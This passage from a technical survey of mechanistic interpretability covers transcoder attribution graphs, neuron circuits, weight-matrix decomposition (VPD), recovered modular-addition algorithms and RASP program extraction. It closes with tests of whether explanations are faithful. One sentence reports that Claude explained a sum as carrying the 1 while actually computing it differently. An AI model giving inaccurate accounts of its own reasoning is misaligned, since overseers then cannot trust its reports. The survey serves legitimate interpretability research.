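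The error terms are another gap, because they contain whatever the transcoder failed to imitate, and nobody can read them. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

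Each graph also describes only one prompt. The transcoder's weights connect every pair of units regardless of the prompt, but many of these connections play no role in practice, so a general picture based on the weights is very noisy. Researchers therefore can't tell from the graph for 36 + 59 whether Claude adds 48 and 27 in the same way, though they can make more graphs and compare them.

Bushnaq and colleagues add that an attribution graph records how much one part influenced another on a prompt, but isn't a program, because nobody could calculate the model's answer from it without running the model. They also object that the transcoder is wider than the layers it replaces and can do things the original couldn't, so it may reach the same outputs in a different way.

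*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a software library that brings together the tools for finding and checking such circuits, so other researchers can make their own graphs.

### The same method with neurons

Researchers used learned features partly because circuits made of neurons seemed far too large. Arora and colleagues showed that these circuits had seemed so large mainly because of how earlier studies measured them.

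Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" rather than "has". The sentences came from an existing benchmark, which pairs each one with a version whose subject is changed from plural to singular or the reverse. The researchers then ranked the model's parts by how much each contributed to the difference between the two verbs' logits.

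Earlier studies looked at the output of each MLP layer, after its second matrix, where the axes are largely arbitrary. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons, which have a privileged basis, and got circuits about 100 times smaller.

The ranking method also mattered. A common method, integrated gradients, moves each activation in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and averages the gradients along the way. It is slow, and in deep models the results are noisy. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which calculates a single gradient in a simplified model:

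score of a neuron = (change in its activation) × (gradient of the logit difference)

If a neuron's activation is 2 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and the gradient is 0.3, its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. The simplified model treats attention shares, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as constants. These simplifications affect only the ranking, because the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

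About 200 of the model's almost 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder units were no smaller. The neuron circuit also has no error terms, because the neurons are part of the model, and finding it required no training.

The method also worked on a harder task than verb agreement. In this task, taken from Anthropic's research, a model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step, the state, and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations.

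Neuron circuits can be very small. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes one in Pythia-1B with 18 neurons, plus attention heads. All 18 neurons ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients.

The paper also compares two ways of giving neurons credit, which differ in how they treat effects that pass through later MLP layers. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, but only 356 of their top 1,024. So the boundaries of a larger circuit are unclear, even though the methods largely agree on the top neurons. Researchers who want a circuit of about a thousand neurons would get mostly different neurons depending on which method they used, and neither method is clearly right.

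### Splitting the weight matrices

Neurons and learned features both describe activations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead take apart the weights that produce them. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

As in singular value decomposition, each piece is a rank-one matrix that reads along a direction v and writes along a direction u. But VPD's directions don't have to be perpendicular, and it can use more pieces than the original matrix has rows or columns, as it would need to if the network stores features in superposition.

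Without further conditions, there are endless ways to split a matrix like this. VPD trains the pieces to meet four aims:

1. The pieces should add up to the original weights.
2. The model should need as few of them as possible for any one input.
3. Removing any combination of the pieces it doesn't need should leave the output unchanged.
4. Each piece should be simple. VPD encourages this by allowing only rank-one pieces and by penalising those that the model needs often, since a piece that does two jobs is needed more often than one that does only one.

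A separate network predicts how necessary each piece is at each position in the text, as a number g from 0 to 1. During training, VPD multiplies the piece by a number between g and 1, then checks whether the model's output has changed. VPD therefore leaves the piece unchanged when g is 1, but may keep it, weaken it by any amount or remove it when g is 0.

### Why VPD chooses ablations that do harm

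The third aim is stricter than the usual test of a circuit, which removes everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose VPD considers 100 pieces unnecessary for some input. Fifty of them each add 0.1 to a logit, and the other fifty each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only the first fifty lowers it by 5.

| What the researchers remove | Change in the logit |
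|---|---|
| All 100 pieces | 0 |
| A random selection | Typically about 0.5 up or down |
| Only the 50 that add to the logit | −5 |

In the usual test, none of the pieces would appear to matter, even though they matter a great deal, because their effects cancel out. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), which introduced an earlier version of the method, removed random combinations of pieces and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. VPD also uses gradients to search for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

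This rule also excludes decompositions that are only lookup tables. Such a decomposition could contain one made-up piece for every training text, designed to produce the right output for that text and used only there. It would need just one piece at a time and reproduce the model perfectly, but it would have nothing to do with how the model works. It fails the third aim because the output has to stay the same when the other pieces are switched back on.

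For the same reason, if one set of pieces explains the model's output for one text and another set explains its output for a second text, a model containing both sets should still give the right output for each. Attribution graphs made with transcoders don't guarantee this.

### VPD on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into pieces. The model used about 10,000 of these pieces in total and needed an average of 205 at each position. When they doubled the number of pieces available to VPD twice, the number in use hardly changed. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available, because features kept splitting into narrower ones.

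Keeping only the necessary pieces at each position raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A bigger problem was that removing certain combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces ruined the output. In a search for the worst combination, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160.

Requiring full resistance to such ablations may be too strict, because with thousands of pieces the search can add up tiny, accidental effects that would never matter in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough, but suggest requiring it for the ablations researchers might realistically want to make.

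They also traced how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 58.6%. First they looked for the smallest set of pieces that predicts "her" when everything else is removed. Then they repeated the search, but required the set to withstand harmful ablations.

| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with everything else removed | Probability after harmful ablations |
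|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89.5% | Below 0.05% |
| 150 | About 100% | 44.3% |

Four of the circuit's six pieces seem to carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two seem to respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Removing one of the first four from the whole model changes its top prediction to "his", which suggests that this explanation is partly right. The model also predicted "his" when the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six pieces they had found for "The prince lost his crown", so it may treat "his" as the default unless something indicates a woman.

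But the six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which is a warning sign. They leave out the large part of the model that handles other possible continuations. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same fault, because researchers found them by removing everything else at once. The longer circuit is probably closer to what the model does, but the researchers didn't try to explain all 150 pieces.

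### Editing the model by hand

If the pieces are the model's mechanisms, changing one should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". Colons have many other uses, so they needed a piece specific to emoticons. VPD had found several that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. The researchers replaced the output direction u of one of these pieces with the direction that raises the logit of "o".

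The edit made the model much more likely to write "o" after the start of an emoticon. For comparison, the researchers trained small corrections to the same matrix with a standard technique called LoRA. A correction trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit for the same probability of "o". One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on the surrounding words but more on other text. The researchers had also chosen emoticons because the model had pieces devoted to them. The experiment shows that a person can use the decomposition to make a deliberate change, but it isn't yet a better way to edit models.

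### VPD on larger models

Two groups that have their own methods tried VPD on larger models and got poor results. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split one matrix in each of three models into pieces. To measure how readable the pieces were, they showed a language model five texts, four in which the same piece was active and one in which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

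| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

They also removed the VPD pieces that seemed most closely connected to a particular feature. In all three models, this was no more selective than removing random pieces. Cao and colleagues suggest that VPD has trouble with deep models because it is trained mainly on the final output, which is many layers away from the matrix being split. Their method is trained on the output of that matrix instead, and ties each piece to a feature in the activations. Unlike VPD, it doesn't require the pieces to withstand harmful ablations.

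In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that the original version of VPD didn't reproduce their models closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits. Researchers with a competing method have less reason to tune VPD carefully, so these results don't prove that it can't scale. But its successes so far come from much smaller models.

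### Choosing between the parts

Each choice of parts makes some things easier to explain and others harder:

| Parts | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Single connections in a sparse model | A person can read every step of a small circuit | Someone has to train a special model at great cost |
| Learned features | They work on commercial models and can represent concepts that no neuron has to itself | They only imitate the model, and attention stays fixed |
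| Neurons | They need no extra training and leave no errors | Some are hard to read, and they don't explain attention |
| Pieces of weight matrices | They describe the model's own weights, including work shared by several heads | Good results so far come only from small models |

The sizes of the circuits are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues' string circuit has 12 nodes, while VPD found 158 pieces for a similar task, closing an angle bracket in "<u, v>". This is partly because the sparse model is far easier to read, but the tests also differ. The string circuit only has to work when everything else is frozen at its average, while VPD's circuit has to keep working under harmful ablations. The circuits also differ in scope, since Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons have to work for many sentences, while VPD's 158 pieces explain one prediction.

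The best choice in practice probably depends on the model. Researchers who want to understand an existing large model could reasonably start with neurons, which are already part of the model, and turn to learned features where no neuron represents the concept they need. Sparse models are more useful for learning what complete circuits look like.

Yan and colleagues try to get sparse connections without training a new model. They approximate a matrix in an existing model by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between the two has only a few inputs and outputs. In models up to Qwen3.5-27B, their circuits needed fewer connections to reach the same scores than those made with transcoders or a modified VPD, and the method used less than 1% as much data. They tested each circuit by ablating everything outside it at once, so they could have missed pieces whose effects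 cancel out.

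## Algorithms recovered from trained networks

An algorithm, unlike a circuit, is a procedure a person could carry out without the network, and it covers every input, including inputs longer than any in the training data. When a transformer copies a list of ten words, its circuit connects particular positions in the text, and a list of twenty words needs a larger circuit. The algorithm is the same for both lists: find the most recently copied word in the original list, then write the word that follows it.

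The account of the bracket counter in Gao and colleagues' code model was an algorithm in this sense, because it applied to lists of any length and predicted which lists the model would get wrong. Researchers have recovered complete algorithms mostly from small networks trained on a single task, and they have studied modular addition more closely than any other task.

### Adding on a circle

To add two numbers modulo p, one adds them, divides by p and keeps the remainder. Clocks work this way, since three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does it. The network gives every possible answer c a score made of terms like this:

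cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the wave repeats as c runs from 0 to p. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which is the case only for the right answer. For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9 and the right answer is 2:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
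| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores highest, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score almost as high. Different wrong answers score high at each frequency, so adding the frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the others.

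The network can't simply take the cosine of a + b − c, because a and b arrive as separate tokens with no numerical value. Writing w for 2πk/p, it can do the job in three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle of the network combines them into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
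3. The output weights for each answer c are cos(wc) and sin(wc), which gives cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

In the example with k = 1, the second step produces −0.22 and 0.97. The output weights for c = 2 are also −0.22 and 0.97, so its score is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1. For c = 3, the weights are −0.90 and 0.43, so its score is 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62.

A matrix can do the last step, which only needs fixed weights, but the second step multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and no single matrix can do that.

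### The evidence from the 2023 network

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, the network could add the remaining pairs almost perfectly. They then applied a Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a list of numbers contains. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the embedding matrix contained only six to any noticeable degree, and the rest of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

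Five frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With only one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. When these five are counted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

The weights from the neurons to the logits had the same structure, consisting almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The functions cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' combined activations along these directions. The formula, a sum of five cosines with one fitted number each, explained 95% of the variance in the about 1.4 million logits the network computes over all pairs and answers.

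Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations to test whether the network depends on these waves, since a good fit doesn't prove that it does. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits badly hurt performance. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When they replaced the activations of 433 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines at a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3%.

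### Why nobody sees this in the raw weights

A wave is easy to recognise when its frequency is low. At higher frequencies, it looks irregular. For p = 7 and k = 3, the weights for the numbers 0 to 6 are

1, −0.90, 0.62, −0.22, −0.22, 0.62, −0.90

Reading every fifth entry instead, wrapping around at the end, gives 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62, which is one smooth wave. With 113 numbers, few people would find the right order by eye. The embedding also mixes several of these waves along largely arbitrary axes.

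*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that modular addition looks like a table of separate entries until one rewrites it in terms of waves. But the analyst has to know which waves to use. Networks that multiply modulo p seemed for a while to have no readable algorithm, because the Fourier transform found every frequency in them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was the wrong transform. Replacing each number with its logarithm turns multiplication into addition, and logarithms also exist in modular arithmetic.

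For p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7, one adds their base-3 logarithms, 4 and 5, to get 9, or 3 modulo 6. The third power of 3 is 6 modulo 7, which matches the remainder when 4 × 5 = 20 is divided by 7. The network's structure is visible only to someone who guesses that the numbers should be ordered by their logarithms. Once the researchers ordered them this way, the embedding contained only a few frequencies and the neurons fell into clear groups.

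### How neurons multiply

Nanda and colleagues showed that the products come out of the MLP layer, but not how its neurons produce them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes this gap and explains the layer as performing a form of numerical integration, in which many neurons together approximate the area under a curve. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a full derivation for networks with one layer of neurons and no attention.

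In their trained networks, each neuron's incoming weights follow a single wave, cos(wj + φ) for the number j. The angle φ is the neuron's phase, which shifts the wave sideways. For inputs a and b, the neuron's total is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 · cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

Suppose the neuron squares this total. Squaring a cosine doubles its angle, so the half disappears from (a + b)/2. The outgoing weight for answer c is cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the phase. Apart from a constant, the neuron then adds this to the score of c:

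cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The algorithm needs the term cos(w(a + b − c)). The other two terms depend on φ and cancel if the neurons' phases are spread evenly round the circle. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough. In the example with p = 7 and k = 1, they add −0.28, −0.32 and 3.03 to the score of the right answer. The first two neurons lower that score, so, as in the equality test, only the sum shows what the group computes.

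The factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) doesn't cancel. When all frequencies are present, it raises the scores of 2a and 2b. For a = 5 and b = 4, these are 10 and 8, or 3 and 1 modulo 7. The right answer scores 1.25, the answers 1 and 3 score about 0.38, and all others score −0.5. He and colleagues prove that the right answer always scores highest, by a margin that grows with the size of the weights.

Their networks use ReLU, not squares. But ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 parts cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases. The part that remains, |x|, treats positive and negative inputs alike, as a square does. He and colleagues tested this by swapping the nonlinear function after training a network to add modulo 23:

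| Function used in place of ReLU | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| \|x\|, x², x⁴ or eˣ | 100% |
| x | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.6% |

Guessing would give about 4.3%. A network that had stored the answers without structure would be unlikely to still work after its nonlinear function was changed, so this result is good evidence for the derivation.

The same mechanism appears in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that takes two pictures representing numbers and produces a picture of their sum. The generator turns its inputs into waves and combines them with the addition formulas for sines and cosines.

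### Using the algorithm to explain training

Nanda and colleagues chose modular addition to study a puzzle called grokking. Their network got every training example right early on but still failed on new pairs of numbers. Thousands of training steps later, it fairly suddenly began to get those right too.

Knowing the algorithm let the researchers measure what happened in between. Throughout training, they tested how well the network still did on its training examples when the five frequencies were removed from its logits. At first this made little difference, so the network must have been relying on memorised answers. From about step 1,400 to step 9,400, the removal did more and more harm, although accuracy on new pairs had barely moved, so the algorithm was already forming alongside the memorised answers. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay, which shrinks all weights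 slightly at every training step, removed the remaining memorisation.

He et al. explain where the frequencies come from. At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. All of them grow, and a frequency grows faster if it starts larger and if the phases of the incoming and outgoing weights already nearly match. One soon becomes much larger than the others. The frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 are therefore probably an accident of the random starting weights, like the special coordinates in the residual stream of a language model.

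### The Clock and the Pizza

The algorithm Nanda and colleagues described became known as the Clock algorithm because it adds two angles, like turning the hand of a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a slightly different network solves the same task in another way. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention shares, so it couldn't use attention to multiply.

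Both networks place the numbers on circles. The network with constant attention then takes the midpoint between a and b. Measured from the circle's centre, the midpoint lies at half the angle of a + b, or exactly opposite. Doubling its angle gives the sum either way. Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza algorithm because the midpoints for the same answer fill a pair of opposite slices.

The method has a weakness. If a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The score of c is

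|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For p = 7 and k = 1, four pairs with the same sum give the right answer these scores:

| a and b | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 6 and 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

The Clock and Pizza algorithms make different predictions. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula 75%. This reduced network was right 33% of the time, and it failed at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it was right 91% of the time, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The logits of the network with ordinary attention depended much less on a − b.

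### Are they really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained hundreds of networks of each kind and found that, in both kinds, the input to the neurons was nearly always a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* with the same phase, which amounts to the midpoint of the Pizza. They found the same thing in the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

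This changes the account of the second step, but most of the 2023 evidence still holds because Nanda and colleagues measured cos(w(a + b)) in the neurons' output. The two kinds of network may also still differ. In the 2023 network, a plain multiple of cos(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' combined activations, but it could have explained only about 81% if the neurons had produced a pure Pizza. Networks with ordinary attention may start from the midpoint and then correct for most of its weakness.

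*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes all these networks as versions of one abstract algorithm, which it compares to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. In the same way, the neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to a group of candidates, and the answer is the number that fits the groups for all frequencies. The groups are only approximate, since a prime number such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by.

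This explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and the networks they trained followed that pattern over a wide range of p.

They defend the broader description with an example from ordinary programming. Breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the waiting nodes in a queue or a linked list, even though the compiled code can differ greatly. That seems reasonable, but the number of algorithms then depends on which differences one cares about, and a more abstract description predicts less. Someone who knew only that a network narrows down candidates couldn't predict that it would struggle more with 6 + 3 than with 5 + 4.

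### Programs from recurrent networks

Working out how a network does modular addition took people a lot of effort, and other researchers have tried to automate such work. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud and colleagues revived the old idea of extracting automata from recurrent networks and added a step that turns the result into Python. They trained small recurrent networks on 62 simple tasks, converted each network's activations into whole numbers or bits, and searched for short formulas that described how these changed from step to step. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit only has to remember whether to carry a 1.

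The method produced correct programs for 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 couldn't solve when asked to write the program directly. It depends on the network's memory consisting of a few whole numbers or bits, so it doesn't carry over easily to transformers, which can look back at every earlier position.

### A programming language for transformers

Transformers need a language that matches the way they work. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed one in 2021 and called it RASP, for "restricted access sequence processing". Its variables hold one value for every position in the text, and it has three main kinds of operation:

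- **Select** compares positions and decides which ones each position should look at.
- **Aggregate** averages a variable over the selected positions.
- **Elementwise operations** compute something at each position separately.

Select and aggregate correspond to an attention head, and elementwise operations to an MLP layer. In a simplified notation, the induction head takes four lines:

```
s1       = select(key position == query position - 1)
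previous = aggregate(s1, token)
s2       = select(key previous == query token)
next     = aggregate(s2, token)
```

The first two lines do what the previous-token head does, and the last two do what the induction head does. The length of the text does not appear in the program.

RASP's operations match the transformer architecture so closely that a computer can compile a RASP program into a transformer's weights. Lindner and colleagues built a compiler called Tracr to do this in 2023. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and turns the operations into attention heads and MLP layers. Researchers can test interpretability methods on the compiled networks because they already know which program each network implements. But trained networks are much messier, so a method that recovers the program from a compiled network may still fail on a trained one.

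### Turning trained transformers back into programs

Huang and colleagues translate ordinary trained transformers into a dialect of RASP. They first make an exact translation, which extends the expansion into paths so that it also covers models with MLP layers. Each path from the input through the attention heads becomes a variable, and the products of the query and key matrices become the comparisons in the select operations.

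The researchers prove that the program computes exactly the same outputs as the transformer, provided that a constant can replace the divisor in layer normalisation. In practice, they fit a constant for each normalisation step and check how much this changes the model's behaviour.

The exact program is usually far too long to read. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the program for a one-layer model had 56 lines and the program for a four-layer model had 16,201,616.

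Huang and colleagues then remove unnecessary parts of the model. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to shut off as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original. They also replace the remaining matrices, where possible, with simple rules such as "the key equals the query". Both programs for finding the most frequent symbol shrank to the same three lines, which count how often each symbol occurs and output the one with the highest share.

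A translation counts as successful if the short program matches the model on at least 90% of test inputs. To match on an input, the program must make the same prediction as the model at every position where the model has to give an answer.

The researchers trained the models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. The results depended strongly on whether a model could handle the longer inputs:

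| Type of task | Can the best model handle longer inputs? | Tasks | Successful translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (sorting, copying and so on) | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Recognising patterns in strings | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Recognising patterns in strings | No | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks that failed were binary addition, copying strings with many repeated symbols, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. In the five pattern tasks where a capable model could not be translated, the model depended on an effect of layer normalisation that no constant could reproduce.

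These results support an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task. The other models could still contain an algorithm, because a program had to match them on long inputs too, where a failing model's answers may follow no sensible rule. Huang and colleagues therefore took six models that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but poor on longer ones, and tried to match them only on the shorter inputs. They successfully simplified three of the six.

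### A bracket counter that works at any length

One of the recovered programs solves a problem similar to the one that Gao and colleagues' code model often got wrong. It reads strings of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep, and decides which symbols may come next. Like the code model, it averages over all the symbols so far, so it only knows the share of each symbol and not the count. But every string begins with exactly one start marker, whose share shrinks at the same rate as the others. The program allows another opening bracket if

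share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of start markers

After the start marker and three opening brackets, the shares are 3/4, 0 and 1/4. Since 3/4 is less than 1, a fourth opening bracket is allowed. After four opening brackets, both sides equal 4/5, so a fifth bracket is not allowed. Multiplying both sides by the length of the string turns the shares back into counts, so the rule holds for strings of any length. The threshold in Gao and colleagues' model didn't adjust to the string's length.

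For each number, the sorting program finds the smallest number larger than it and writes that next. People can follow these programs, but simple rules replaced only 34% of the select operations and 19% of the elementwise ones. To understand the rest, someone has to read tables of weights, though their rows and columns stand for known symbols or positions.

The models are also tiny by current standards, with at most four layers. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a short RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they think it might contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are the best evidence that language models contain such programs.

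### One program, many circuits

Huang and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, each copy with different random starting weights. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, pruning left seven different circuits across the ten copies, but all ten led to the same program because the copies had put the same steps in different places. A researcher who compared only the circuits might have concluded that the networks worked differently.

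Nine of the ten models that reverse a list could be translated, yielding five circuits and four programs. The link between whether a model could be translated and whether it handled longer inputs was weaker than the main results suggest. In one copying task, all ten models handled longer inputs but only seven could be translated. In a task that combines three majority votes, two models could be translated although none of the ten handled longer inputs.

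Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether it is possible to tell that two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and the other two count. They compiled each program into a transformer, then made 100 variants of each transformer that carry out the same program with different weights and architectures.

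One test for whether two networks share an algorithm compares their internal activations with those of variants of each network. If a network resembles the other's variants as closely as its own, the two probably share an algorithm, and the score is close to 1. The score was high for networks that ran the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflected how closely related two programs were.

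Sun and Toneva then applied the test to language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes use one circuit for this and that Pythia models use another. The average score was at least 0.73 within each family and 0.13 between them. If this holds for other tasks, researchers could work out an algorithm in a small model and check whether a larger one uses it too. For now the test saves less work than that, because researchers must know which parts of a language model belong to the circuit before they can make its variants.

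## How to tell whether a recovered explanation is correct

An explanation of a network is faithful if it describes the computation the network performs. People easily confuse faithfulness with matching the network's outputs, being convincing, or being useful. For example, Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 was convincing, and that method gives the right answer, but Claude computed the sum differently.

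*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses an invented example to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Suppose a program highlights the words that supposedly led a model to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would do better with these highlights because they would trust the answers whose highlights look sensible, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

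Jacovi and Goldberg also think people shouldn't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model. Every explanation simplifies, so it will always differ from the model on some input. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, instead of calling it faithful or unfaithful.

### Predicting new behaviour

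A faithful explanation should help people predict what the model does on inputs that the researchers didn't use to find the explanation. Barez and colleagues measure this as the difference between people's accuracy with the explanation and without it. If people predict 60% of a model's answers unaided and 80% with the explanation, the explanation adds 20 percentage points. The unaided baseline is necessary because people can often guess what a competent model will say.

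Predicting a network's mistakes is harder than predicting its correct answers, so the bracket counter's failures on long lists were strong evidence for the explanation. But this test compares only outputs, so it can't distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same right and wrong answers.

### Removing the mechanism, or everything else

Ablation tests the inside of the model. Ablating everything outside a circuit shows only whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, so the "faithfulness" score, which comes from this test, measures less than its name suggests. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, researchers ablate the circuit itself.

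A mechanism can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the contributions of two attention heads add up to more than 1, and each head contributes 2. Either head is sufficient alone, so neither is necessary. If the threshold were 3, both heads would be necessary and neither would be sufficient alone. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model: without further assumptions, researchers can't infer anything about how much a part's removal matters from how much the part can change the answer when they insert its value from another input.

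Researchers who change a model's behaviour by altering some of its parts often call those parts "the" mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that such an experiment doesn't show that the parts are necessary or that they are the only ones that would work. Barez and colleagues recommend testing both claims and comparing the results with those for randomly chosen parts of the same size.

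### How the choice of ablation changes the verdict

A transformer has no neutral setting that means "this part is missing", so researchers have to put some value in its place:

| Replacement | What the rest of the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero | A value that may never occur in normal use |
| The average over many inputs | The usual level, without information about this input |
| The value from another input | A realistic value, but possibly the wrong information |

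*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 10, and a later neuron has a bias of −10 to compensate. Setting the first neuron to zero disrupts the second, so the first seems important even though it carries no information. Replacing the activation with its average would change nothing. Replacing an activation with its value from another input is more disruptive. If a neuron is 1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, a value from a random input will often indicate the wrong mark.

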